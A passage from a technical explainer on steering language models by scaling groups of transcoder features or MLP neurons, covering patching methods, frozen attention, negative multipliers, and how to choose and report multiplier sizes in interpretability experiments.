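m_held(i) = m(i) + (α − 1) × (a₁d₁(i) + a₂d₂(i) + …)

Here m(i) is the unsteered MLP output at layer i, and d₁(i) is the first feature's output vector for that layer. The layer-3 MLP can no longer respond to the edit at layer 2, so the total drop is 6. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs compute as usual.

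Constrained patching leaves out the effects that scaling the group would have had inside the range. In the two-feature example, suppose the group contains A but not B. If the researcher sets A to zero and ends the range at layer 1, B falls from 3 to 1, and the logit difference drops by 3. If the range extends to layer 2, B stays at 3, and the logit difference drops by only 1. Extending the range to the last layer would freeze every MLP in the model, so the researcher would measure only the effects that bypass the MLPs.

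The right layer range depends on which layers contain the intermediate steps. On the acronym prompt, the features for "Analytics" work mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off for ranges that end before layer 13 and to shrink for longer ones. A range can also be too short, so Hanna and colleagues patched layers 16 to 21 in their Dallas experiment to have a range late enough for every steered feature to have an effect.

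In many of their experiments, Ameisen and colleagues tried several end layers for each group and reported the one with the largest effect. This is reasonable for showing that a group can affect the answer, but it makes comparisons between groups less reliable because each group is measured over its own most favourable range of layers. Plotting the effect against the end layer would show how much the choice matters.

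Iterative patching lets the change spread within the range. After editing the chosen features, the program recomputes the later features in the range, then returns the result to the model. Recomputing can switch on features that were inactive. This method captures indirect effects that constrained patching leaves out, but it relies on the transcoder to predict them. Each step encodes and decodes the model's state again, so errors accumulate.

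Ameisen and colleagues measured how quickly this kind of prediction gets worse by making the same changes in the original model and in a version built from transcoder features, with the reconstruction errors held constant. One layer later, the resulting shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Iterative patching over a long range therefore partly tests the transcoder. Constrained patching over a short range is safer for checking a specific link in an attribution graph. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues set every feature in the graph to zero over a range of three layers. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect on later features was 0.72, although the set-up guarantees some of that agreement.

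Neurons need neither method, because each neuron writes only to its own layer. Arora and colleagues hold the neurons in the group at their new values and let all the other neurons change in response, including those in layers between the group's members.

### Freezing attention patterns

An attention block computes how much each token position should take from every earlier position, then copies information in those proportions, which are called the attention pattern. Steering can change both the information and the pattern. Ameisen and colleagues keep the pattern from the unsteered run, so a steered feature can change only the information copied between positions.

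They freeze the attention patterns because their attribution graphs also assume fixed patterns, and an experiment under the same assumption is a fairer test of the graph. However, the experiment misses any effect that works by redirecting attention. For example, a model that has read "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" will predict "Sally" because it attends to the name that followed the earlier "Aunt". If a researcher suppressed the features for "Aunt" with the pattern frozen, the model would still attend to "Sally", and those features would seem less important than they are.

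Multiple-choice questions raise the same difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In their graph, the answer "B" traced back to features active around that option, but the graph did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. They found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They tentatively suggest that the features guide attention to the right letter.

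Freezing attention is appropriate for testing a graph. When the aim is to learn how a group affects the model's answer, attention should be free to change, as it is under Arora and colleagues' definition, which fixes only the group's activations. Running both versions takes little compute, and the difference between their results estimates how much of the group's effect depends on changes in attention.

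### Software

The library circuit-tracer, which Hanna and colleagues wrote partly with researchers from Anthropic, finds transcoder features, draws the attribution graph and runs interventions. An intervention consists of a layer, a token position, a feature number and a new value. For example, (8, 3, 3829, 5.0) sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5 at position 3. Because the library takes a value instead of a multiplier, the user has to record the activations first and multiply the stored values by α. The library uses iterative patching unless the user selects constrained patching. It can also compute attributions for the difference between two logits, which helps in choosing a group of features to scale.

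The package page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 lists transcoders for several families of open-weight models, including Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Gemma-2-2B runs on a free online GPU.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lets users steer a model without programming. A user generates a graph, collects features into a group and sets a strength. Lin (2025) demonstrated this on the Dallas prompt in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Steering the "capital" group negatively changed the answer to Texas, and steering the "Texas" group negatively changed it to Albany, the capital of New York. Users can also add features that are not in the graph, as Lin did with a California feature to get Sacramento. The website is convenient for trying out an idea, but a sweep over many multipliers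 and prompts is easier in code. The circuit-tracer page mentions steering on Neuronpedia only for Gemma-2-2B. In a later newsletter, Neuronpedia (2026) announced graphs that include attention, which may help with the effects that are missed when attention patterns are frozen.

For neurons, Arora and colleagues published their code as the circuits library of Transluce, the research organisation where they did the work. Their method saves memory because it needs no transcoder. They describe their tracing code as inefficient because it computes gradients one at a time.

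General-purpose tools also work. *NNsight*, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), lets a researcher change activations with ordinary Python code while the model runs. A line that multiplies an activation in place acts on the value recomputed after any changes to earlier layers, so a group with features in several layers needs a separate first run to save the original values.

### Settings to report

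Published experiments differ on most of these choices, as three examples show.

| Setting | Ameisen and colleagues, acronym prompt | Arora and colleagues, Dallas question | Hanna and colleagues, Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 18-layer research model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma-2-2B |
| Features | Cross-layer transcoder | MLP neurons | Cross-layer transcoder |
| Multiplier | −1 | One value per group, from −4 to 4 | −4 for Texas; California set to 10 times a saved value |
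| Activations multiplied | Stored | Stored | Stored |
| MLPs outside the group | Held up to an end layer | Free | Held in layers 16 to 21 |
| Choice of layers | Largest effect for each group | Not needed | One fixed range |
| Attention patterns | Frozen | Free | Not stated |

A report should give all of these, along with the exact prompt, the two answer tokens and the token positions. It should also say whether the program steers the special token that many models place at the start of every text. Jørgensen and Hansen steered it, but Hanna and colleagues did not when they multiplied Spanish features by −2 to make Gemma-2-2B continue a Spanish sentence in English. For learned features, the report should also name the transcoder or autoencoder and say how the program treats the reconstruction error. If the researcher tried several layer ranges, the report should give the results for all of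 them.

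## What a negative multiplier does

A negative multiplier reverses a group's effect on a score. If the group contributes A to the score in the unsteered run and later layers respond in proportion, scaling it by α changes its contribution to αA. With α = −1, a group that raised the score by 3 now lowers it by 3.

On the Dallas question, Llama's logit for Austin is about 4.1 higher than its logit for Texas. Suppose one group contributes 3 of this difference and the rest of the model contributes 1.1.

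| α | Group's contribution | Logit difference | More likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 4.1 | Austin |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.6 | Austin |
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 | Austin |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.4 | Texas |
| −1 | −3 | −1.9 | Texas |

Every multiplier below 1 lowers the logit difference, but the group's contribution changes sign only below 0. At 0.5 the group still contributes towards Austin, at half its usual strength. A lower logit difference therefore doesn't show that the group's contribution has become negative.

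The top answer changes at a different value again, where the group's contribution exactly cancels everything else. If L is the unsteered logit difference, this happens at

α = 1 − L ÷ A

which is about −0.37 in the example. A group that contributed 6 instead of 3 would change the answer at about 0.32, while still favouring Austin. The single neuron that Arora and colleagues scaled, L23/N8079−, is a real case, since it changed most of the answers without any multiplier below 0.

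### Comparing −1 with ablation

The score changes by (α − 1)A, so ablation (α = 0) lowers it by A and a multiplier of −1 lowers it by 2A. If the response is proportional, the score at 0 should lie halfway between the scores at 1 and −1. In the table, the score at 0 is 1.1, which is halfway between 4.1 and −1.9.

Researchers often use negative multipliers because ablation, which sets the multiplier to 0, changes the output too little, but the two experiments support different claims. In the example, Austin is still three times as likely as Texas after ablation, so the model does not need the group to prefer Austin. At −1 the answer changes because the group now pushes towards Texas. Ablation changes the top answer only if the group contributes more than the whole logit difference, while a multiplier of −1 changes it if the group contributes more than half. A claim that the model depends on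 a group should therefore rest on the result at 0, even if the result at −1 is more striking.

The doubling can fail when a later feature has a threshold. Suppose the group contains only feature P, which has an activation of 3. Each unit of P directly adds 0.5 to the logit difference. P also activates a later feature Q, outside the group. Q's activation is P − 1, or zero if that is negative, and each unit of Q adds 1 to the logit difference.

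| α | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Combined contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 12.5 | +9 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | +4.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.5 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | −5 |

Q has already reached zero at α = 0 and can't fall any further, so lowering α to −1 adds only the direct effect of P. The total change is about 1.4 times the effect of ablation, not twice. A ratio below 2 in a real experiment may have this cause and doesn't mean the code is wrong.

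### Groups that lower the answer

Inhibitory groups normally reduce the score, so scaling one by a negative number raises it. The table gives the four combinations for a contribution of +3 or −3.

| Normal effect on the score | Sign of α | New contribution | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it (+3) | Positive | Still raises it (+6 at α = 2) | Up if α is above 1, down if below (+3 at α = 2) |
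| Raises it (+3) | Negative | Lowers it (−3 at α = −1) | Down (−6 at α = −1) |
| Lowers it (−3) | Positive | Still lowers it (−6 at α = 2) | Down if α is above 1, up if below (−3 at α = 2) |
| Lowers it (−3) | Negative | Raises it (+3 at α = −1) | Up (+6 at α = −1) |

Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball" with 65% probability. In the attribution graph, a group of features related to basketball raises the logit of "basketball" and lowers the logit of "football". Reversing this group should therefore raise the "football" logit, even though the experimenter has not changed any football feature. Such a rise would show that the group normally lowers the "football" logit, but not that the reversed group represents football.

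Whether a group counts as inhibitory depends on the score. The basketball features inhibit the football logit, but they increase the logit difference "basketball minus football" because they raise the basketball logit and lower the football logit. If the researcher subtracts in the other order, the same group is inhibitory for the difference. Writing down the score and the expected sign before the experiment prevents much confusion.

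Inhibitory neurons are common enough to matter. Arora and colleagues list the neurons whose attribution best distinguishes sums with a particular last digit when Llama adds two-digit numbers. For ten of the 48 entries, the attribution is lower for those sums than for others. One of these neurons, L31/N5580−, has an average attribution of −1.77% of the output score when the sum ends in 2 and almost zero otherwise.

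Although scaling an inactive feature cannot activate it, reducing other features that inhibit it can. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for familiar people and things in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppress "can't answer" features. Reducing the features for familiar people and things might therefore switch the "can't answer" features on.

Because of thresholds, a negative multiplier can reveal an effect that doubling a feature misses. Suppose an inhibitory feature P has an activation of 3, and the feature it suppresses, Q, has an activation of 2 − P, or zero if that is negative. Q is zero at both α = 1 and α = 2, but rises to 2 at α = 0 and to 5 at α = −1. A researcher who only doubled P would wrongly conclude that it has no effect on Q.

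### Learned features have one sign

Ameisen and colleagues' transcoder features use an activation function called JumpReLU, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then outputs the input itself, so a feature's activation is never negative. If a feature has an activation of 3 and an output vector d, a multiplier of −1 makes it output −3d, which it never does on any text without steering.

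A negative multiplier takes the feature off-distribution. The first half of the change, from 3d to 0, removes something the model computed and leaves the feature at a value it often has on other prompts. The second half, from 0 to −3d, adds a vector that the feature's training gives no meaning to. The residual stream as a whole may not be as unusual, because other parts of the model can write in a direction close to −d. But the examples used to label the feature can't show what −d will do, because they all come from texts where its activation was positive.

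Designers of learned features choose this one-sidedness on purpose. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train features that predict the next layer's features. On each token they keep a fixed number of features and set the others to zero. They keep those with the largest values, not the largest absolute values, so that active features write along their own output vectors and no feature represents two different things, one for each sign.

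### Neurons can have two

Neurons in Llama's MLPs can be strongly active with either sign. These MLPs are gated, which means that each activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g and u are two weighted sums of the MLP's input, and SiLU(g) = g ÷ (1 + e^(−g)). SiLU is close to g when g is large and positive, and it never falls below about −0.28. The other factor, u, can be any number. The activation is therefore strongly negative when g is large and u is negative, which happens on ordinary text.

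Reversing the sign of a neuron's activation can thus move the neuron into a state with its own meaning. Arora and colleagues' results on addition include several examples.

| Neuron | Last digit of the sum when negative | Last digit of the sum when positive |
|---|---|---|
| L28/N10436 | 7 | 6 |
| L28/N9154 | 8 | 7 |

On 23 + 34, the activation of L28/N10436 should be negative and support 57. A multiplier of −1 makes it positive, as it is on sums ending in 6, so it may both remove support for 57 and add support for 56. The reversed activation may also be larger than the neuron's usual positive values, since its average attribution is 1.70% on sums ending in 7 and 0.36% on sums ending in 6. Arora and colleagues identified these roles by attribution and do not report steering the neurons with negative multipliers, so the shift towards 56 is a prediction.

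A neuron's positive and negative activations can have unrelated meanings. According to its automatic descriptions, L22/N82 activates positively on the word "than" in comparisons and negatively on subject pronouns. These descriptions summarise what activates the neuron, not how it affects the output, but the description for the opposite sign is still worth reading before reversing a neuron.

### Reversing a direction need not give the opposite concept

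Reversing a direction that represents "hot" may not give one that represents "cold". Arora and colleagues collected data on antonyms that provide a rough test. They asked Llama for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages and listed the neurons whose attributions best distinguished each word from the others. Six neurons have an average attribution of at least 0.3% in magnitude for both words of an opposite pair, and five of them have the same sign for both words. For example, a neuron for temperature is negative for both "hot" and "cold". The sixth switches from positive for "big" to negative for "small". This evidence is weak because a question about the opposite of "hot" also involves "cold", but it doesn't support the idea that a neuron usually has opposite signs for antonyms.

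Numbers are a clearer case because a digit has no natural opposite. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In their attribution graph, one path computes the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision, and the paths combine to give 95. The researchers set each group of features to the negative of its usual value.

| Group reversed | Role | Effect on the answer |
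|---|---|---|
| "_6" | Last digit of 36 | Confidently 98 |
| "_9" | Last digit of 59 | 91 |
| "_6 + _9" | Looks up the last digit of the sum | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| "sum = _95" | The final result | Spread over a wider range |

Reversing either digit group suppressed the later features on the last-digit path, including the lookup group, and left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. Reversing the features for the approximate size of 36 or 59 suppressed the size estimate and left the last-digit path mostly intact. Both results agree with the graph, and the first explains why both wrong answers are still in the nineties.

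The last digits are harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing "_9" should give 92, which has the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. They advise readers to take such numerology "with a grain of salt".

The observed answers correspond to replacing 6 with 9 and 9 with 5, which fits no obvious rule. A circular arrangement of the digits doesn't explain them either. If the model spaced the ten digits evenly around a circle, the opposite of 6 would be 1 and the opposite of 9 would be 4, so both sums would end in 0.

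The lookup group behaves more as if its information had disappeared, since the model still gets the sum roughly right but not its last digit. The confident 98, by contrast, looks as though the reversed "_6" features had supplied a new digit. Running the same test at α = 0 would help show whether they did. If ablation spreads the answer over several numbers and only α = −1 gives 98, then the 8 comes from the reversed vector and is little evidence of how the model normally adds.

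### Six groups on the Dallas question

An experiment by Arora and colleagues on the Dallas question shows what a negative multiplier can establish. They steered six groups of neurons, using one multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group. The groups contain 23 neurons in total, which they picked by hand from 257 with high attribution because their descriptions were especially meaningful.

| Group | Neurons | Positive / negative activations | Examples of what activates them | Did the top answer change? |
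|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 2 / 4 | Capitals, including Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | 2 / 4 | States and statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 1 / 1 | Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 1 / 1 | Texas | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 1 / 3 | Text about capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 3 / 0 | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

The sign in a neuron's label describes its activation, not its effect on the answer. Five of the groups mix positive and negative activations, and 13 of the 23 neurons have negative activations on this prompt. A negative multiplier makes those 13 activations positive, so "negative steering" of a group does not mean giving its neurons negative activations.

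Suppressing the Texas group made Llama answer with the capitals of other states, and two neurons were enough to cause this. This is good evidence for an intermediate step that represents the state, because the model still named a capital and lost only the information about which one. The reversed Texas neurons did not point to a single "opposite" state, and there is no reason to expect them to. The rest of the model still favours capitals, so another capital becomes the most likely answer.

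Lindsey and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using groups of transcoder features that they chose before measuring any effects. Setting the "Dallas" group to a negative multiple of its value reduced the activity of the "Texas" features and made the model answer with other state capitals, but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Doing the same to the "say a capital" group made the model answer with words that are not capitals. Both results make sense if each intervention removed one component of the answer and left the others.

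The Llama results don't rank the groups by importance, because each group had its own multiplier. At α = −4, the expected change is five times the change from ablation, so a group could change the top answer while contributing only a little more than a fifth of the logit difference.

### Positive and negative steering compared

A fair comparison between strengthening and weakening a group uses multipliers equally far from 1 rather than 0. If the response is proportional to α − 1, then α = 2 and α = 0 change the score by +A and −A, and α = 3 and α = −1 change it by +2A and −2A. Comparing 2 with −2 is misleading because the expected changes are +A and −3A. Similarly, the expected changes in a sweep from −4 to 4 range from −5A to +3A, so negative steering will look stronger even if the response is proportional.

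Additive steering avoids this complication because its neutral value is 0. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) added the output vectors of sparse-autoencoder features to the residual stream of three small chat models, using both positive and negative coefficients. Each model tends to answer open-ended questions such as "What fascinates you?" with its own narrow vocabulary, which in Qwen3-1.7B, for example, comes from philosophy of mind. The researchers looked for the features behind these habits.

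In all three models, suppressing a leading feature cut this vocabulary to 9–40% of its usual rate. Amplifying the feature introduced the vocabulary into recipes and explanations of car engines in Qwen and Llama, but not in Gemma. A researcher who tested only positive multipliers on Gemma would have missed much of the feature's effect.

Steering three Qwen features together produced an even clearer asymmetry. A coefficient of +500 introduced philosophical vocabulary into practical instructions. Using −500 replaced the content of recipes and tyre-changing instructions with placeholder text and sent the engine explanation into a loop, rather than making the instructions more practical.

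Even a positive coefficient can reduce the behaviour that a feature's label describes. One Qwen feature is most active when the model says that it is only an AI. Without steering, such disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity. Strong amplification, with a coefficient of +1000, reduced this to 0%. At +500 the model spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Gemma made a comparable switch at −200, from disclaimers to a collective "we", and its answers were coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that which sign produces such an effect varies by model, and that researchers have to find it by trying a range of values.

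These experiments measured how often certain words or phrases appeared in generated text. This measure creates some asymmetry, because a rate of 87.5% can rise by only 12.5 percentage points but can fall by 87.5. A logit difference has no such ceiling, so the same features might look more symmetric if measured that way. Such switches between voices may also be rare. A search through the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent example, though many of the steered texts were already incoherent at the strengths where the voice changed.

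Averaging over the two signs can hide an asymmetry completely. Kaneko and colleagues steered the sentiment of text in both directions and reported the average size of the two changes:

sentiment shift = ½ × (|change from positive steering| + |change from negative steering|)

Their method scored 0.167 on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Changes of 0.167 in each direction would give this score, but so would 0.30 in one direction and 0.034 in the other. They also chose a separate steering strength for each direction so that both changed the model's output distribution by the same amount. This makes methods easier to compare but removes information about how the model responds to steering of equal strength in opposite directions. Reporting the two changes separately, along with the strengths, would preserve that information.

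How clear the meaning of a negative multiplier is also depends on where the direction came from. Kaneko and colleagues built their sentiment direction by comparing positive sentences with negative ones, so moving backwards along it should plausibly make text more negative. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) instead compares text that shows a behaviour with neutral text, and uses positive strengths to elicit the behaviour and negative strengths to suppress it. This comparison gives no information about an opposite behaviour, so a negative strength can only be expected to suppress the original one. The same is usually true of a feature group chosen from an attribution graph, because the graph describes only what the group does at its ordinary activation.

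## Choosing the size of the multiplier

The simplest design uses the same multiplier, such as 0 or −1, for every group. This leaves almost nothing to tune, and readers can compare the groups without wondering whether one was treated differently. However, the same multiplier can change the model by very different amounts depending on the group.

### Equal multipliers, unequal doses

Scaling a group of features by a multiplier α changes the logit difference by roughly (α − 1) times the sum of the features' contributions. Each feature's contribution is its activation times the change in logit difference per unit of that activation. When the contributions have the same sign, the same multiplier therefore has a larger effect on a group with more features, higher activations or a larger change per unit of activation.

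Ameisen and colleagues needed a larger multiplier for one group of features in their acronym prompt. Their "say _A" group, which promotes an A as the second letter, contains a single feature, while their "say D_" group contains six. Scaling "say _A" by −1 had only a minor effect on the logit of the answer, "DAG", but scaling it by −5 had a larger one. They explain the weak effect at −1 partly by the group's size and partly by its indirect influence on the answer, through the "say DA_" group.

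With made-up numbers, suppose that every feature has an activation of 2 and a link of 0.1.

| Group | Contribution | Change at α = −1 | Change at α = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Six features | 1.2 | −2.4 | −7.2 |

The single feature would need a multiplier of −11 to match what the six features do at −1.

Whether this is a problem depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how much the model relies on each group for this prompt should use the same multiplier throughout, because a group's size, activation and links all affect that reliance. A small effect then means the group contributes little. But if the question is whether a group has any link to the answer, a small group may need a larger multiplier before the effect is visible.

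Adding vectors of equal length instead would not equalise their effects. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 34.9%. Ablating one feature barely changed this. Ablating another raised it to 40.3%, although it changed the model's internal state only a quarter as much. They picked the example afterwards as an illustration, but Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ablated every feature on 20 prompts. A feature's influence in the attribution graph predicted the effect of ablating it on the output better than its activation did.

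### Why ablation can fall short

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of multipliers "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". To change the model's prediction, they often had to use negative multiples, because setting features to zero did too little. When they introduced features that were inactive on the prompt, they often used activations well above the features' typical values. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes the mechanism correctly.

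One likely reason is that the group is incomplete. Suppose everything in the model that represents Texas contributes 6 to a logit difference of 4.1, but the group contains only a third of it and contributes 2. Ablating the group leaves a difference of 2.1, so the answer stays Austin. Ablating the whole concept would have left −1.9. The group alone reaches −1.9 at a multiplier of −2. In general, if a group captures a share s of a concept, then

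α = 1 − 1 ÷ s

has the same effect as ablating the whole concept, as long as the response is proportional. A multiplier of −1 is therefore the right correction for a group that captures half of the concept, and −5 for one that captures a sixth. Researchers rarely know the share, so a large negative multiplier rests on a guess about how much the group is missing.

An effect can also look too small because part of the concept is in the reconstruction error, or because constrained patching blocks some of the group's indirect effects.

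A model can also reach an answer by parallel paths. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one path to "basketball" starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from the name. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer's logit but a smaller one on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel. When a second path can support the answer by itself, ablating the first may change very little, and that small effect correctly measures how much the model depends on the first path. A multiplier of −5 might still change the answer, but only by outweighing the second path.

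Later components can also compensate. Ameisen and colleagues mention that features inactive in the unsteered run might switch on and dampen the change.

The size of the multiplier needed to change an answer can't show whether the group is incomplete or the model has a parallel path, but further ablations can help. If adding closely related features to the group makes ablation more effective, the group was probably incomplete. If ablating two groups together has a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, each was probably compensating for the loss of the other.

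### Can a large enough push change any answer?

An obvious objection to large multipliers is that they might change the answer regardless of what the group normally does. There is a mathematical basis for this worry. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse what happens when a researcher adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream. Every later attention block and MLP normalises its input, so its output stays bounded while αv keeps growing. At very large strengths, αv swamps everything else, and the logits approach

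W·LN(v) for positive α, and W·LN(−v) for negative α

where LN is the final normalisation and W is the matrix that produces the logits. Neither expression depends on the prompt.

In Llama, the normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so LN(−v) = −LN(v). The logit differences approached at huge positive and huge negative strengths are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign. For almost any vector, even a random one, one of these strengths will make Texas more likely than Austin. Scaling a group also amounts to adding a vector, so the same argument applies to groups that write to the last token position.

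The usual reply is that the pattern of effects is still informative. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that with attention frozen, suppressing A reduces B almost automatically, because the graph and the experiment rely on the same linear calculation. The real test is whether C and the answer then change as the graph predicts. For example, when the model was given 36 + 59, reversing a group of last-digit features left its estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, which would be unlikely if the intervention had disrupted the model generally.

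This reply is convincing when the researcher wrote down the expected pattern beforehand and the multiplier is moderate. It is much weaker when the only result is a new top answer at a multiplier of −5, since many unrelated groups of features might also produce one. The effect should also have the expected sign at multipliers close to 1, where the model is still near its ordinary state.

### Sweeping over a range

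Running the experiment at many multipliers avoids the need to justify a single value. It also takes little compute, since each multiplier needs only one pass through the model per prompt.

Arora and colleagues ran a sweep of this kind on the single neuron L23/N8079−, which they chose because it had the highest attribution in their "say a capital" group. On each of the 50 questions, they scaled the neuron by nine multipliers, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city at each step.

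The design is strong in that the range extends equally far on either side of 1, includes ablation (a multiplier of 0), and is the same for every question. Because the neuron supports the capital, the answer presumably switched to the state at multipliers between 0 and 1, which is stronger evidence than a changed answer at −4.

For a logit-difference experiment, a reasonable default set of multipliers is −1, 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3. These values are symmetric around 1, and the ones close to 1 give the slope of the curve there. For example, if the logit difference is 3.25 at 0.75 and 4.75 at 1.25, the slope is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3, which estimates the group's contribution. If the unsteered logit difference is 4, a straight line with this slope predicts a logit difference of 1 at a multiplier of 0. A very different measured value means that the curve bends.

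The table gives invented examples of four common shapes, all with an unsteered logit difference of 4.

| Shape | α = −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | Later layers respond in proportion |
| Saturating | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4 | 5.7 | 6.0 | Later features reach zero, or normalisation limits the effect |
| Threshold | −3 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | Later layers absorb small changes but not large ones |
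| Turning back | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Opposing effects take over, or the model is breaking down |

If the logit difference changes linearly with the multiplier, the slope summarises the whole experiment and the choice of multiplier hardly matters, but for any other shape it matters a great deal. On the saturating curve, lowering the multiplier from 0 to −1 produces almost no further change in the logit difference. On the threshold curve, a researcher who tested only 0 would conclude that the group is unimportant, while one who tested only −1 would think it decisive, so a report should include the results at both values.

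#### Why thresholds occur

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism that could produce thresholds. They suggest that a model's layers pull a disturbed internal state back towards states that occur on natural text. These states form regions called basins, and steering changes the model's behaviour when it pushes the state across the boundary into another basin.

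To test this, they rotated a state gradually, keeping its length constant, and measured how fast the output of several later layers changed. The output changed slowly near natural states and fastest at around 90 degrees on either side. Two natural states usually had a barrier between them, where the output changed quickly. Artificial states, made by shuffling the coordinates of real ones, generally had no barrier between them. They also found separate basins for refusing and complying in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Pushing the state into the refusal basin at a single token position was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

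These experiments give a reason to expect some groups to have little effect until the multiplier is large. But they rotate states or add vectors, so they don't prove that a threshold in a scaling sweep has the same cause.

#### Why to plot the logit difference

As the multiplier increases, a token's probability can show a threshold or reverse direction even when the logit difference changes linearly. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, every logit changes in proportion to the steering strength, but the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as tokens whose logits rise faster overtake them. The following example uses a vocabulary of three tokens.

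| Strength of the push | Logits of Austin, Texas and Houston | Austin minus Texas | Probability of Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0, −6 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 4, 2, −2 | 2 | 12% |
| 2 | 4, 4, 2 | 0 | 47% |
| 3 | 4, 6, 6 | −2 | 47% |
| 4 | 4, 8, 10 | −4 | 12% |
| 5 | 4, 10, 14 | −6 | 1.8% |

The probability of Texas rises and then falls back to its starting value, although its logit keeps increasing relative to Austin's at the same rate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed such peaks in real language models too. They also found that the probability that a steered text expresses the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, which is easy to mistake for a threshold inside the model.

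If the logit difference itself reverses direction as the multiplier changes, the code is worth checking first. Multiplying recomputed activations instead of stored ones can make the logit difference change nonlinearly with the multiplier. In the earlier two-feature example, this makes the contribution reverse direction at α = −0.5.

### Where steering breaks down

Guo and colleagues measured how well a gradient-based prediction holds as steering gets stronger. In GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they added and subtracted the output vectors of single sparse-autoencoder features at the last token of the prompt. For very small steps, the prediction matched the measured effect almost exactly. They then used steps equal to one and five times each feature's maximum activation on the test prompts. The ranges below cover all four models and two ways of selecting features.

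| Step size | Steered runs in which the top answer token changed | Features whose effect differed from the prediction by more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × maximum activation | 2–22% | 4–24% |
| 5 × maximum activation | 15–68% | 39–74% |

Guo and colleagues label the last column "breakdown", meaning that the prediction breaks down, though the model may still produce sensible text. The figures may understate how often the curve bends, because the measured effect combines the two directions, which cancels some kinds of curvature.

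These experiments add vectors, so their step sizes need converting. For a feature with activation a, adding k times its maximum activation is the same as using the multiplier

α = 1 + k × (maximum activation ÷ a)

If a feature is already at its maximum, steps of five times the maximum in either direction correspond to multipliers of 6 and −4. A multiplier of −4 on a strongly active feature is thus in the range where the gradient often predicted the effect poorly. If the feature is weakly active, the same multiplier changes its activation much less.

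Generated text can become incoherent at strengths where a single prediction still looks reasonable, because each strange token becomes part of the input for the next. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has only a narrow useful range when a researcher adds the output vector of an Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15. Asked "Who are you?", the model describes itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produces repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it shows no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentions the tower at 11. Across a larger set of prompts, the best strength was about half the typical length of the residual stream vector at that layer, or roughly twice the feature's maximum recorded activation. Clamping the feature worked somewhat better than adding its vector. Neither method multiplies the feature's existing activation, so these values don't translate directly into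 multipliers.

The useful range may still be similar for different features of the same model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024) describes a "sweet spot" of strengths that preserved the model's general abilities and was mostly the same for all 29 features tested. If that holds more widely, a researcher could find a safe range once per model and use it for every group.

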